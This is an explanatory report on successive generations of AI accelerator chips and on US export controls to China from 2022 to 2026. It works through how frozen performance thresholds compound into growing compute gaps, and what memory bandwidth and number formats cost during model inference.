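# Cumulative effects of losing access to successive generations of AI chips

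## What does each new generation of AI chips bring, and what do the restrictions withhold?

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors that perform the large matrix multiplications that AI models run on. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market, and Huawei sells the leading Chinese line, Ascend. Designers now release a new generation roughly every year, and since October 2022 the United States has kept the faster chips from China. If a country misses several generations in a row, the lost improvements compound, because each generation builds on the speed of the one before.

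How far a country falls behind when it loses access to new AI chips depends on the measure. Its total computing power may lag by more than its best chip does if its factories also make fewer chips, or by less if it buys more of them. Its AI models may lag by a different amount again, because better software gets more out of the same hardware. All three gaps depend on the performance of the individual chip and on the wording of the rules that restrict it.

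### What an accelerator does

Nvidia's AI accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images by repeating the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. AI models suit that design because most of their work is multiplying matrices and vectors, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). In 2017 Nvidia began adding tensor cores, circuits that only do this kind of multiplication. In one tick of the chip's clock, each first-generation tensor core could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third. That takes 64 multiply-accumulate steps, each of which counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers quote a chip's total in operations per second (FLOP/s). One petaFLOP/s, or PFLOPS, is a million billion operations per second.

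Developers use these chips for two jobs, the first of which is training. A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them over trillions of words until the model predicts text well. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is six operations per weight for each of 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2022, would need about 200 years to do this at its peak 16-bit speed. Ten thousand of them, working together without any loss, would need about a week. Real systems run well below peak speed, but the example shows why training depends on how much arithmetic the chips can do in total and how well thousands of them work together.

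Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less work per request than training but continues for as long as people use the model. It has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, fetching the weights again for each token. Patel and Singh describe decode as memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. A chip can therefore be excellent at one stage and mediocre at the other, which matters a good deal for what the export rules let through.

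### What changes from one generation to the next

Makers advertise AI chips by their arithmetic speed. This speed rises when factories pack transistors more densely, when designers give more of the chip to tensor cores, and when they put more silicon in one package. The largest single piece of silicon (a die) that factories can make is about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing. Nvidia's Blackwell generation gets past that limit by joining two such dies.

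Part of the advertised gain comes from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits (FP16) can distinguish about 65,000 values, eight bits (FP8) 256, and four bits (FP4) only 16. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed and halves the memory the model occupies, but loses some accuracy. Chips need new circuits to support new formats. Nvidia's 2020 generation has none for FP8, and FP4 arrived with Blackwell in 2024. Headline comparisons between generations can therefore mislead. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Nvidia's claim of a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024 because it compares an FP16 speed of 19 trillion operations per second with an FP4 speed of 20,000 trillion. The later figure also assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips two of every four numbers because they are zero. Without the factor of two for sparsity and the factor of four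 for the shorter format, the gain is about 130-fold.

Accelerators keep the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. The memory's size determines whether a model fits. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB in FP16, which is too much for the 80 GB of an H100 but just fits in the 141 GB of its successor, the H200. In FP8 the weights take up 70 GB and fit on either chip. The memory's bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read per second, determines how fast decode runs.

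No single chip can train a large model, so chips also need fast links to one another. Nvidia joins 72 Blackwell chips into one rack, whose internal network carries 900 GB/s in each direction for each chip. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain, and its chips can work almost as one. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 100 GB/s, according to Epoch AI, so programmers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside.

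Newer chips use less energy per operation. Based on Nvidia's published peak power and FP16 speed, the A100 of 2020 uses about 1.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, the H100 about 0.7 and the B200 of 2024 about 0.44. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can thus do nearly three times as much arithmetic with B200s as with A100s. Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. For an older manufacturing process, Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Part of any generation's saving therefore comes from using shorter number formats and placing memory closer to the processor.

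The table compares the main chips. All speeds are peaks for dense arithmetic, without sparsity. Most of Nvidia's entries come from its published specifications for server modules, and the 910C's arithmetic and link speeds come from Huawei's published specifications. The B300's FP4 speed, Rubin's memory bandwidth and the 950DT's figures come from Epoch AI. "None" means that the chip has no circuits for the format, and a dash means that the maker's headline figures include no speed for it. The last column shows total processing performance, the measure in US export rules.

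| Chip | Year | FP16 (PFLOPS) | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, both directions (TB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | none | none | 80 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 0.15 | 0.30 | none | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 15,832 |
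| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 180 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 54,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | 3.6 | 140,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.8 | none | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 12,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | – | 1.0 | 2.0 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8,000 |

A newer chip does not improve on every specification. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The B300 beats the B200 only in FP4 and memory size, so a developer who still works in FP16 gets no faster arithmetic from it. Huawei's 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C, which Epoch AI attributes to Huawei shrinking the dies to get more working chips from a less mature manufacturing process. The 950DT does add short number formats, somewhat faster memory and much faster links.

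### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, needs a single number that works for every format. It uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits per number)

A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length, with a multiply-accumulate counted as two operations. For the H100 in FP16, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The FP8 result, 1,979 × 8, is the same because halving the bit length doubles the speed. The H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, reaches 148 × 16, or about 2,400. If formats give different results, the Bureau uses the highest, and it ignores sparsity.

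The export controls set a performance threshold of 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations a second, or 600 trillion operations on 8-bit integers. The A100 scores 4,992, just above the threshold, and the H100 scores more than three times the threshold.

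The 2022 control applied only to chips that also met a second condition: links carrying at least 600 GB/s in total, exactly the A100's speed. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while a chip working alone can do without fast links, so link speed looked like a way to single out the parts of an AI supercomputer. But because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the control by slowing the links without reducing the arithmetic speed. It sold China the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical to the A100 and H100 apart from slower links and, on the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

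The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route. Officials had learned that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", so they stopped using link speed as a criterion and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Buyers could still get around the TPP limit by buying many small chips that each stay under 4,800. If an H100 were cut into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960 and pass, and the four together would equal the original. The Bureau therefore added a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. An H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of about 19. Each quarter would have the same density, because cutting up a chip reduces its speed and its area by the same proportion.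 Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip also needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92, so the quarters would need one.

Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 on its own would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards, which the government did not want to control, according to analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Density distinguishes new, efficient designs from old ones that need much more silicon to reach the same speed. A seller cannot hide a powerful product by splitting it into parts, because the calculation covers everything on a circuit board.

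Below these limits, exporters could ship some data-centre chips to China if they notified the Bureau in advance and it did not object. This rule covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The H20 falls outside both ranges. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and on a die the size of the H100's its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2.

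As the table shows, the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic throughput, but the same link speed, more memory and higher memory bandwidth. The 2023 thresholds withheld almost nothing except arithmetic throughput. That loss greatly slows training and prefill but need not slow decode.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Under the US rule of 7 October 2022, officials were to refuse most applications to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule's stated aim was to limit China's use of advanced computing for military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. It also covered chips made outside the United States if they were the product of American technology or software. Without that provision the rule would have had little effect, because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

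In October 2023, the Bureau introduced the new thresholds just described. That month it also extended the controls to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to prevent chips from reaching China through a third country. It also began to require licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China.

New controls in December 2024 covered HBM sold separately, as stacks that a chip designer could attach to its own processor. They again use a density threshold, restricting stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that, in practice, HBM2 generally remains available to China, but HBM2E and newer standards do not.

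A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required authorisation for chip exports to a broad set of additional countries. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But the Trump administration told officials that month not to enforce it. Kharon, a risk-intelligence company, reported that the administration argued the framework would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries.

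Policy towards China then loosened in early December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, links the payment to a 25 per cent tariff on chips entering the United States on their way to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales. The H200 and AMD's MI325X,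 whose TPP is about 20,900 on AMD's figures, fall within the TPP and bandwidth limits, while the B200 exceeds both. The 2022 and 2023 rules did not limit a finished chip's memory bandwidth.

The Bureau released its latest rule on 16 November 2026 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule requires licences for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 H100s. It also adds licence requirements for five more countries and formally withdraws the Diffusion framework.

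### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

Controls on finished chips mainly restrict sales. Refusing a licence blocks that purchase but does not affect chips the buyer already owns. The exception is the November 2026 rule. According to National Law Review, a foreign data centre can need authorisation under this rule even for chips it has already installed, if it gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than the limit. A refusal takes effect at once, and a government can reverse its policy almost as quickly, as the H200 decision showed.

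Controls on chipmaking equipment limit which chips a country can make for itself. They began with the same October 2022 rule, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security moved them into a companion text, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). They cover people as well as machines. Americans need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, which includes servicing equipment already there. Unlike a buyer of finished chips, a factory depends on its suppliers for years after it has paid for the machines.

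Controls on chipmaking equipment work slowly, and buyers who have warning can weaken them by buying tools early. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had come without notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers substantial time to acquire key tools. Once the controls take hold, they limit how advanced China's domestic chips can be. Epoch AI expects that without the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC will be unable to get past roughly a 5-nanometre-class process before the end of the decade. Chinese buyers who lose access to Nvidia's chips fall back on what domestic factories can produce, so the harm from the chip restrictions depends partly on the equipment restrictions.

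A related control covers Chinese designers who prefer to use a foreign factory. If they used American software to design a chip above the thresholds, they need a licence to send the factory the design files. The factory cannot determine a chip's TPP from its design files, as CSET points out, and has to rely largely on what the customer declares. Since 2023 it has therefore had to investigate any order for a chip that combines HBM with more than 50 billion transistors.

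Memory controls restrict a part that every strong accelerator needs, so they limit how many a country can assemble as well as how good each one is. A Chinese factory may make plenty of processor dies and still have too little HBM for them. Epoch AI considers HBM supply the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese firms prepared for these controls too, storing more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Huawei has also built a second version of its newest chip, the 950PR, which probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory, and sells it for prefill, where bandwidth matters least.

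Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the memory rule does not apply to HBM already built into a finished accelerator. Only the accelerator limits apply in that case. Each H200 that the Bureau licenses therefore brings 141 GB of recent HBM into China, a kind of memory that Huawei may not buy for its own chips.

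## How does a frozen limit turn into a growing gap?

The American thresholds are fixed, while chips get faster every year. The A100, from 2020, only just exceeds the TPP threshold of 4,800, while Rubin, from 2026, has 29 times the threshold. A buyer who must stay below a frozen limit falls further behind each year, even if officials never tighten the rule.

Three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security advisor described the older US policy as a "sliding scale" in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). The country had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". A sliding scale keeps the lag fixed because foreign buyers can always get chips of a certain age, so the chips they can buy keep improving.

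### Frozen limits and fixed lags

Let g be the factor by which the best chip's performance grows each year. Two buyers start with the same chip, and one of them can never buy anything better. After t years, the ratio between their newest chips is

gap under a frozen limit = gᵗ

If the restricted buyer can instead always buy chips that are L years old, the passage of time cancels out:

gap under a fixed lag = gᵗ / gᵗ⁻ᴸ = gᴸ

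Suppose g is 1.62, about the rate at which the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown. Under a frozen limit, the gap is 2.6 times after two years, 6.9 times after four and 48 times after eight. Under a two-year lag, it stays at 2.6 times, though the absolute difference still grows. If the starting chip has a speed of 1, the leader's chip has a speed of 6.9 in year four and the lagging buyer's 2.6, a difference of 4.3. In year eight the speeds are 48 and 18, a difference of 30.

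The gap compounds only under a frozen limit, because each year's improvement multiplies the gap that earlier years opened. With a frozen limit, a buyer needs seven permitted chips to match one new chip in year four, and 48 in year eight. With a two-year lag, the buyer needs 2.6 in both years.

Some members of Congress want to tie the limit to what China can make. In a 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued against pegging exports to American technology, for example by selling China the fourth-best American chip (a fixed lag) or a chip with half the leading performance (a fixed ratio). Under either rule, China's permitted chips would improve as fast as America's. He proposed allowing only chips marginally better than the best that China produces at commercial scale. His later bill, H.R. 8306, sets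 the ceiling at 110 per cent of that level, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*.

Under such a rule, if China's own best chip improves by a factor of h each year, the gap is multiplied by g/h each year, so it widens only while American chips improve faster. The same applies to a frozen limit once domestic chips overtake the permitted imports, as Huawei's 910C has overtaken the H20 in arithmetic speed. The formula gᵗ therefore gives the gap for a buyer with no other source of chips.

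### How fast the best chips improve

The result is very sensitive to g, because any error in g compounds over four or more years. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated growth rates from the published specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each specification, first for the fastest chip of each year and then for all the chips. The table gives their rates and the factor by which each specification would grow in four years.

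| Specification | Growth per year, all chips | Factor after four years | Growth per year, fastest chips | Factor after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 6.9 | 68.7% | 8.1 |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 2.3 | 29.8% | 2.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 2.3 | 29.6% | 2.8 |
| Price at release | 14.8% | 1.7 | 22.7% | 2.3 |
| Power | 4.6% | 1.2 | 8.6% | 1.4 |

Across all the chips, FP16 speed doubles every 1.43 years, and memory size and bandwidth each double every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A buyer stuck with one chip for four years would therefore fall about 6.9 times behind in arithmetic but only 2.3 times behind in bandwidth. The loss would be much greater in training and prefill than in decode.

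Epoch AI finds that 16-bit speed grows much more slowly, at 36 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate, a frozen limit produces a 3.4-fold gap after four years, rather than a 6.9-fold one. The two groups disagree less about memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers 47 accelerators, estimates that bandwidth doubles about every four years, with a range of three to five.

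Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of devices and the treatment of tensor cores. Epoch AI's newer data cover about 170 devices from many makers, including some that few AI developers use, while theirs cover only the dominant product line. They use the speed of a chip's ordinary cores until 2016 and of its tensor cores from 2017, so the jump between the two counts as growth. Together with the arrival of FP16 circuits a year earlier, that jump raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. Epoch AI keeps ordinary and tensor speeds in separate series and counts the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats on top of its 36 per cent.

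Adding tensor cores was a one-time gain, which is a reason to distrust the higher rate as a forecast, but chips released since then have kept up most of the pace. The B200 is 7.2 times as fast in FP16 as the A100, which came four years earlier and also has tensor cores. From the A100 to Rubin, speed rises about 13-fold in six years, or 53 per cent a year. That is nearer to the MIT group's rate than to Epoch AI's, though some of the gain comes from putting two dies in a package.

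Memory bandwidth grew much faster across the same flagship chips than the trend for all chips, so the table understates the bandwidth gap between flagships. Bandwidth rose fourfold from the A100 to the B200 and elevenfold from the A100 to Rubin. More than half of the 102 GPUs use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, which lowers the average. A buyer limited to the A100 since 2020 would now be about 13 times behind in FP16 speed, 11 times in bandwidth and 3.6 times in memory size.

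Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates will continue. Many of the gains came from shorter number formats and multi-die packages, which they expect to yield less soon. If g falls, the gap under a frozen limit still grows, but more slowly.

### The gaps under the actual rules

Del Sozzo and colleagues also compared the TPP of the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with that of the best one that could be exported. Their leading chip is the B300, which they credit with 14,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, and therefore a TPP of 56,000. (Nvidia's less rounded figure gives 54,000.) They found that the B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best exportable chip under the 2022 rule and 23.6 times under the 2025 rule. The gap fell back to 3.54 times when the government agreed to allow H200 sales.

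These figures follow from the chips' specifications. Under the 2025 thresholds, the best Nvidia chip for China was the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, so the ratio is 56,000 / 2,368, or 23.6. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, which gives a ratio of 3.54. The 2022 rule gives the same ratio because it allowed the H800, and the H800 and H200 both have the H100's arithmetic speed.

Most of the 23.6-fold gap comes from Nvidia's design of the H20, which cut the H100's arithmetic speed by a factor of 6.7. The remaining factor of 3.54 comes from progress between the H100 in 2022 and the B300 in 2025. When a restriction starts with a slower chip, the gap is therefore R × gᵗ, where the initial ratio R stays fixed and gᵗ keeps growing.

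The next table adds comparisons with Rubin and with the B300 in FP16 alone. The TPP and per-dollar gaps to the B300 come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the others follow from the specifications.

| Best permitted Nvidia chip | Gap to B300 in TPP | Gap to B300 in FP16 | Gap to B300 in TPP per dollar | Gap to Rubin in TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 23.6 | 15 | 5.16 | 59 |
| H200 | 3.54 | 2.3 | 2.57 | 8.8 |

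The TPP figures for the B300 use its FP4 speed, which is about three times its FP8 speed instead of the usual two. For developers who work in FP16 or FP8, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as an H200.

The gaps per dollar are smaller because newer chips cost more. They imply that the B300 costs about 4.6 times as much as the H20 and 1.4 times as much as the H200. A buyer with a limited budget but plenty of electricity and space therefore loses much less than a chip-for-chip comparison suggests. These figures are rough because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its data-centre chips and large customers negotiate their own. If the US government's 25 per cent charge raised the H200's price by the same proportion, the per-dollar gap would be about 3.2.

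The gap of 3.54 for the 2022 rule needs more caution. That rule put no frozen limit on arithmetic, because it exempted chips with slow links. While it was in force, China could buy the H800, which had the same TPP as the H100. The gap would have reached 3.54 only if the rule had stayed in force until 2025 and Nvidia had never made a slow-link version of Blackwell. Nvidia probably would have made one, since it had already made the A800 and H800.

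The researchers' "2025 rule" is the Diffusion framework, which the government never enforced, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The lack of enforcement does not affect the gap of 23.6, because the chip thresholds behind it date from October 2023 and did apply to China.

All three estimates assume that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip. They also cover only Nvidia's products. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that the January 2026 rule names, would narrow the gap with the B300 to 2.7.

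Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves doubt that such gaps last. They cite Britain's complete failure to keep its textile machinery from foreign rivals during the first industrial revolution. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because copying a machine lets a rival catch up if the machine then changes slowly. If the leader's chips improve by 50% every year, a rival that copies one immediately starts to fall behind again.

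### What happens when officials reset the limit

The H200 decision shows that officials can change a frozen limit. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that they "should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If officials raised the limit at regular intervals, the gap would grow by g each year and drop at each revision. Over many years the average gap would be stable, as under a fixed lag.

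But the January 2026 rule does not schedule another revision. The Bureau of Industry and Security also extended the easier licensing only to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit just under the rule's ceilings, as it did with the H20. When Rubin arrived later that year, the gap rose from 3.5 to 8.8 in TPP, but only from 2.3 to 4 in FP16.

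### From the newest chip to the total stock

Companies keep using their old chips, so a performance gap between the newest chips takes time to fully affect total computing power. Suppose two buyers each add 100 chips a year for four years. One buys chips with the same performance every year, and the other buys chips that are 1.62 times as fast as the previous year's. The table gives their purchases in units of one first-year chip's performance.

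| Year | Computing power added, unrestricted buyer | Computing power added, restricted buyer | Gap between newest chips | Gap between total stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 162 | 100 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 263 | 100 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 428 | 100 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

After four years the newest chips differ by a factor of 4.3, but the unrestricted buyer's total of about 950 is only 2.4 times the restricted buyer's 400. After n years of purchases the gap between the stocks is

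(gⁿ − 1) / (n × (g − 1))

By year eight it has reached 9.5, while the gap between the newest chips is nearly 30.

Chips bought before the restriction slow the process further. If both buyers had started with 400 first-year chips each, the unrestricted buyer's total stock after four years would be only 1.7 times the restricted buyer's. Retiring old chips speeds the process up. If both buyers scrap each chip after four years, the unrestricted buyer replaces old chips with much faster ones, while the restricted buyer replaces them with identical ones. From year five on, the gap grows by the full 62 per cent a year.

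The example also assumes that both buyers can afford the same number of chips. If they have equal budgets instead, the relevant measure is performance per dollar, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found grew by 41 per cent a year in FP16. If the price of the older chip stays constant, four years of equal spending produce a 2.8-fold gap between the newest purchases and a 1.8-fold gap between the stocks. For a buyer short of electricity, the relevant measure is performance per watt, which has grown by 55 per cent a year for the fastest chips. In that case the gap is nearly as large as the one between single chips.

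### How the factors multiply

The computing power that a developer can actually use is the product of three numbers:

useful computing power = peak speed per chip × number of chips × utilisation

Useful computing power is the peak speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the real workload achieves. Because these factors multiply, moderate disadvantages can combine into a large one. If a developer's chips are 3.54 times slower than a rival's, it has half as many of them, and it reaches 30 per cent utilisation to the rival's 40, then the rival has 3.54 × 2 × 1.33, or about 9.4, times as much useful computing power. If the developer had twice as many chips as the rival, it would be only 2.4 times behind. In practice the factors also affect one another, since it is harder to keep a larger number of chips busy.

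Growth rates multiply in the same way. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, reproduces an Epoch AI estimate that the leading AI supercomputers became about 2.5 times as powerful each year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips per cluster and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. A developer that cannot get better chips but adds chips at the usual pace therefore falls behind by a further factor of 1.6 each year. To keep up for four years, it would have to increase its number of chips 39-fold, while its rivals would need less than a sevenfold increase.

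The gaps in arithmetic and bandwidth, by contrast, do not multiply with each other. At any moment, either the arithmetic units or the memory limits a chip's speed, so only one gap applies. Suppose a workload on the older chip spends half its time limited by each, and the newer chip has 6.9 times the arithmetic speed and 2.3 times the bandwidth. The newer chip finishes the job about 3.4 times faster and spends most of its time on the memory-bound half.

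Frozen limits on total computing power tighten faster than frozen limits on single chips, because the leader's total grows with both the number and the speed of its chips. Under the Diffusion framework, countries that were neither close American allies nor restricted destinations such as China would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that to about 50,000 high-end GPUs. The same quota would cover only about 5,600 Rubin chips. The rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), also sets a fixed limit, equal to about 750 H100s but only 86 Rubins.

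In his letter, Moolenaar proposed capping China's total computing power, including that from chips it makes itself, at 10 per cent of America's. The cap would rise as fast as the American total, and America would keep at least ten times as much computing power as China.

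## What do less memory and older number formats cost when a model runs?

A buyer limited to older chips loses more arithmetic speed than memory bandwidth, and how much each loss matters depends on the job. At peak speed, an H20 takes nearly seven times as long as an H100 to process a prompt, but it generates the answer slightly faster for a single user.

### What limits a chip's speed

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple model of what holds a program back. It starts from the number of operations the program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. The processor cannot run faster than the lower of two limits:

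attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph, the bandwidth limit is a line that slopes up to meet the flat line of peak arithmetic speed, forming the outline of a roof. The lines meet at a break-even point, equal to peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth. For an H100 in FP8, this is 1,979 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 590 operations per byte. A workload that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up, while extra bandwidth would not speed up a workload that does more.

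A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt's tokens together, so if each weight is stored in 8 bits (one byte), a prompt of 8,000 tokens requires about 16,000 operations per byte of weights. That is far above break-even on any current chip, so arithmetic speed determines how long prefill takes. For a model with 70 billion weights, the prompt requires about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. At peak FP8 speed, these take 0.6 seconds on an H100, 0.25 seconds on a B200 and 3.8 seconds on an H20.

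Decode for a single user is the opposite case. The chip has to read all 70 GB of weights to produce one token, and it performs only two operations per byte. Its maximum speed is therefore its bandwidth divided by 70 GB:

| Memory bandwidth | Chips with this bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 TB/s | Huawei Ascend 950PR | 23 |
| 4 TB/s | Nvidia H20, Huawei Ascend 950DT | 57 |
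| 8 TB/s | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 114 |
| 22 TB/s | Nvidia Rubin | 314 |

These figures don't depend on arithmetic speed. A B200 can do the arithmetic for 32,000 tokens a second, but the weights don't arrive from memory fast enough to reach that rate.

Real systems fall well short of the bandwidth limit too. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an example using eight B200s, which have 64 TB/s of bandwidth between them. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model that uses only some of its weights for each token, needs about 21 GB per token in a 4-bit format, so one user could in theory get 3,047 tokens a second. In an 8-bit format the limit is about half that. The fastest specialised software reached 494 tokens a second at 8 bits, and the best conventional software reached 136. Much of the shortfall comes from delays as the chip starts and synchronises thousands of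 small steps and waits each time for memory to respond. SemiAnalysis points out that this response time has not improved, while bandwidth per chip has grown two- to threefold with each generation. A single user may therefore gain less from a new chip than its bandwidth suggests.

### Batches, long conversations and full memory

Serving one user at a time leaves nearly all of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so operators batch many users' requests together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for everyone in the batch. With 100 users, it performs 200 operations per byte of weights instead of two. Counting only the weights, an H100 would reach its break-even point at about 295 users and an H20 at 37. Up to that point, adding users would take almost no extra time.

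This slows each user's answer. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

Batching also uses up memory. To produce the next token, a language model has to relate it to all the earlier ones. It does this with two sets of numbers per token, known as keys and values, which the chip stores so that it need not calculate them again. This store is the KV cache, and Patel and Singh give its size as

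bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, its key-value cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token. That is 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens and 43 GB for one of 131,072 tokens (128K). The model's attention design makes the cache much smaller than it would otherwise be. GPT-3, which lacks such a design, would need 618 GB of cache for a 128K conversation, compared with 350 GB for its weights.

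The next table applies this to single chips that hold a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits per weight. The last column is the leftover memory divided by the 1.3 GB that each short conversation needs.

| Chip | Maximum speed for one user (tokens/s) | Break-even point in FP8 (operations per byte) | Conversations of 4,096 tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 48 | 590 | 7 |
| H20 | 57 | 74 | 19 |
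| H200 | 69 | 410 | 53 |
| B200 | 114 | 560 | 82 |
| B300 | 114 | 560 | 162 |
| Rubin | 314 | 800 | 162 |

On every one of these chips, memory runs out before the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. The H100 has room for only seven short conversations and cannot hold even one 128K conversation. Operators avoid this limit by spreading the model over several chips. Eight H100s together have 640 GB, enough for the weights and about 425 short conversations.

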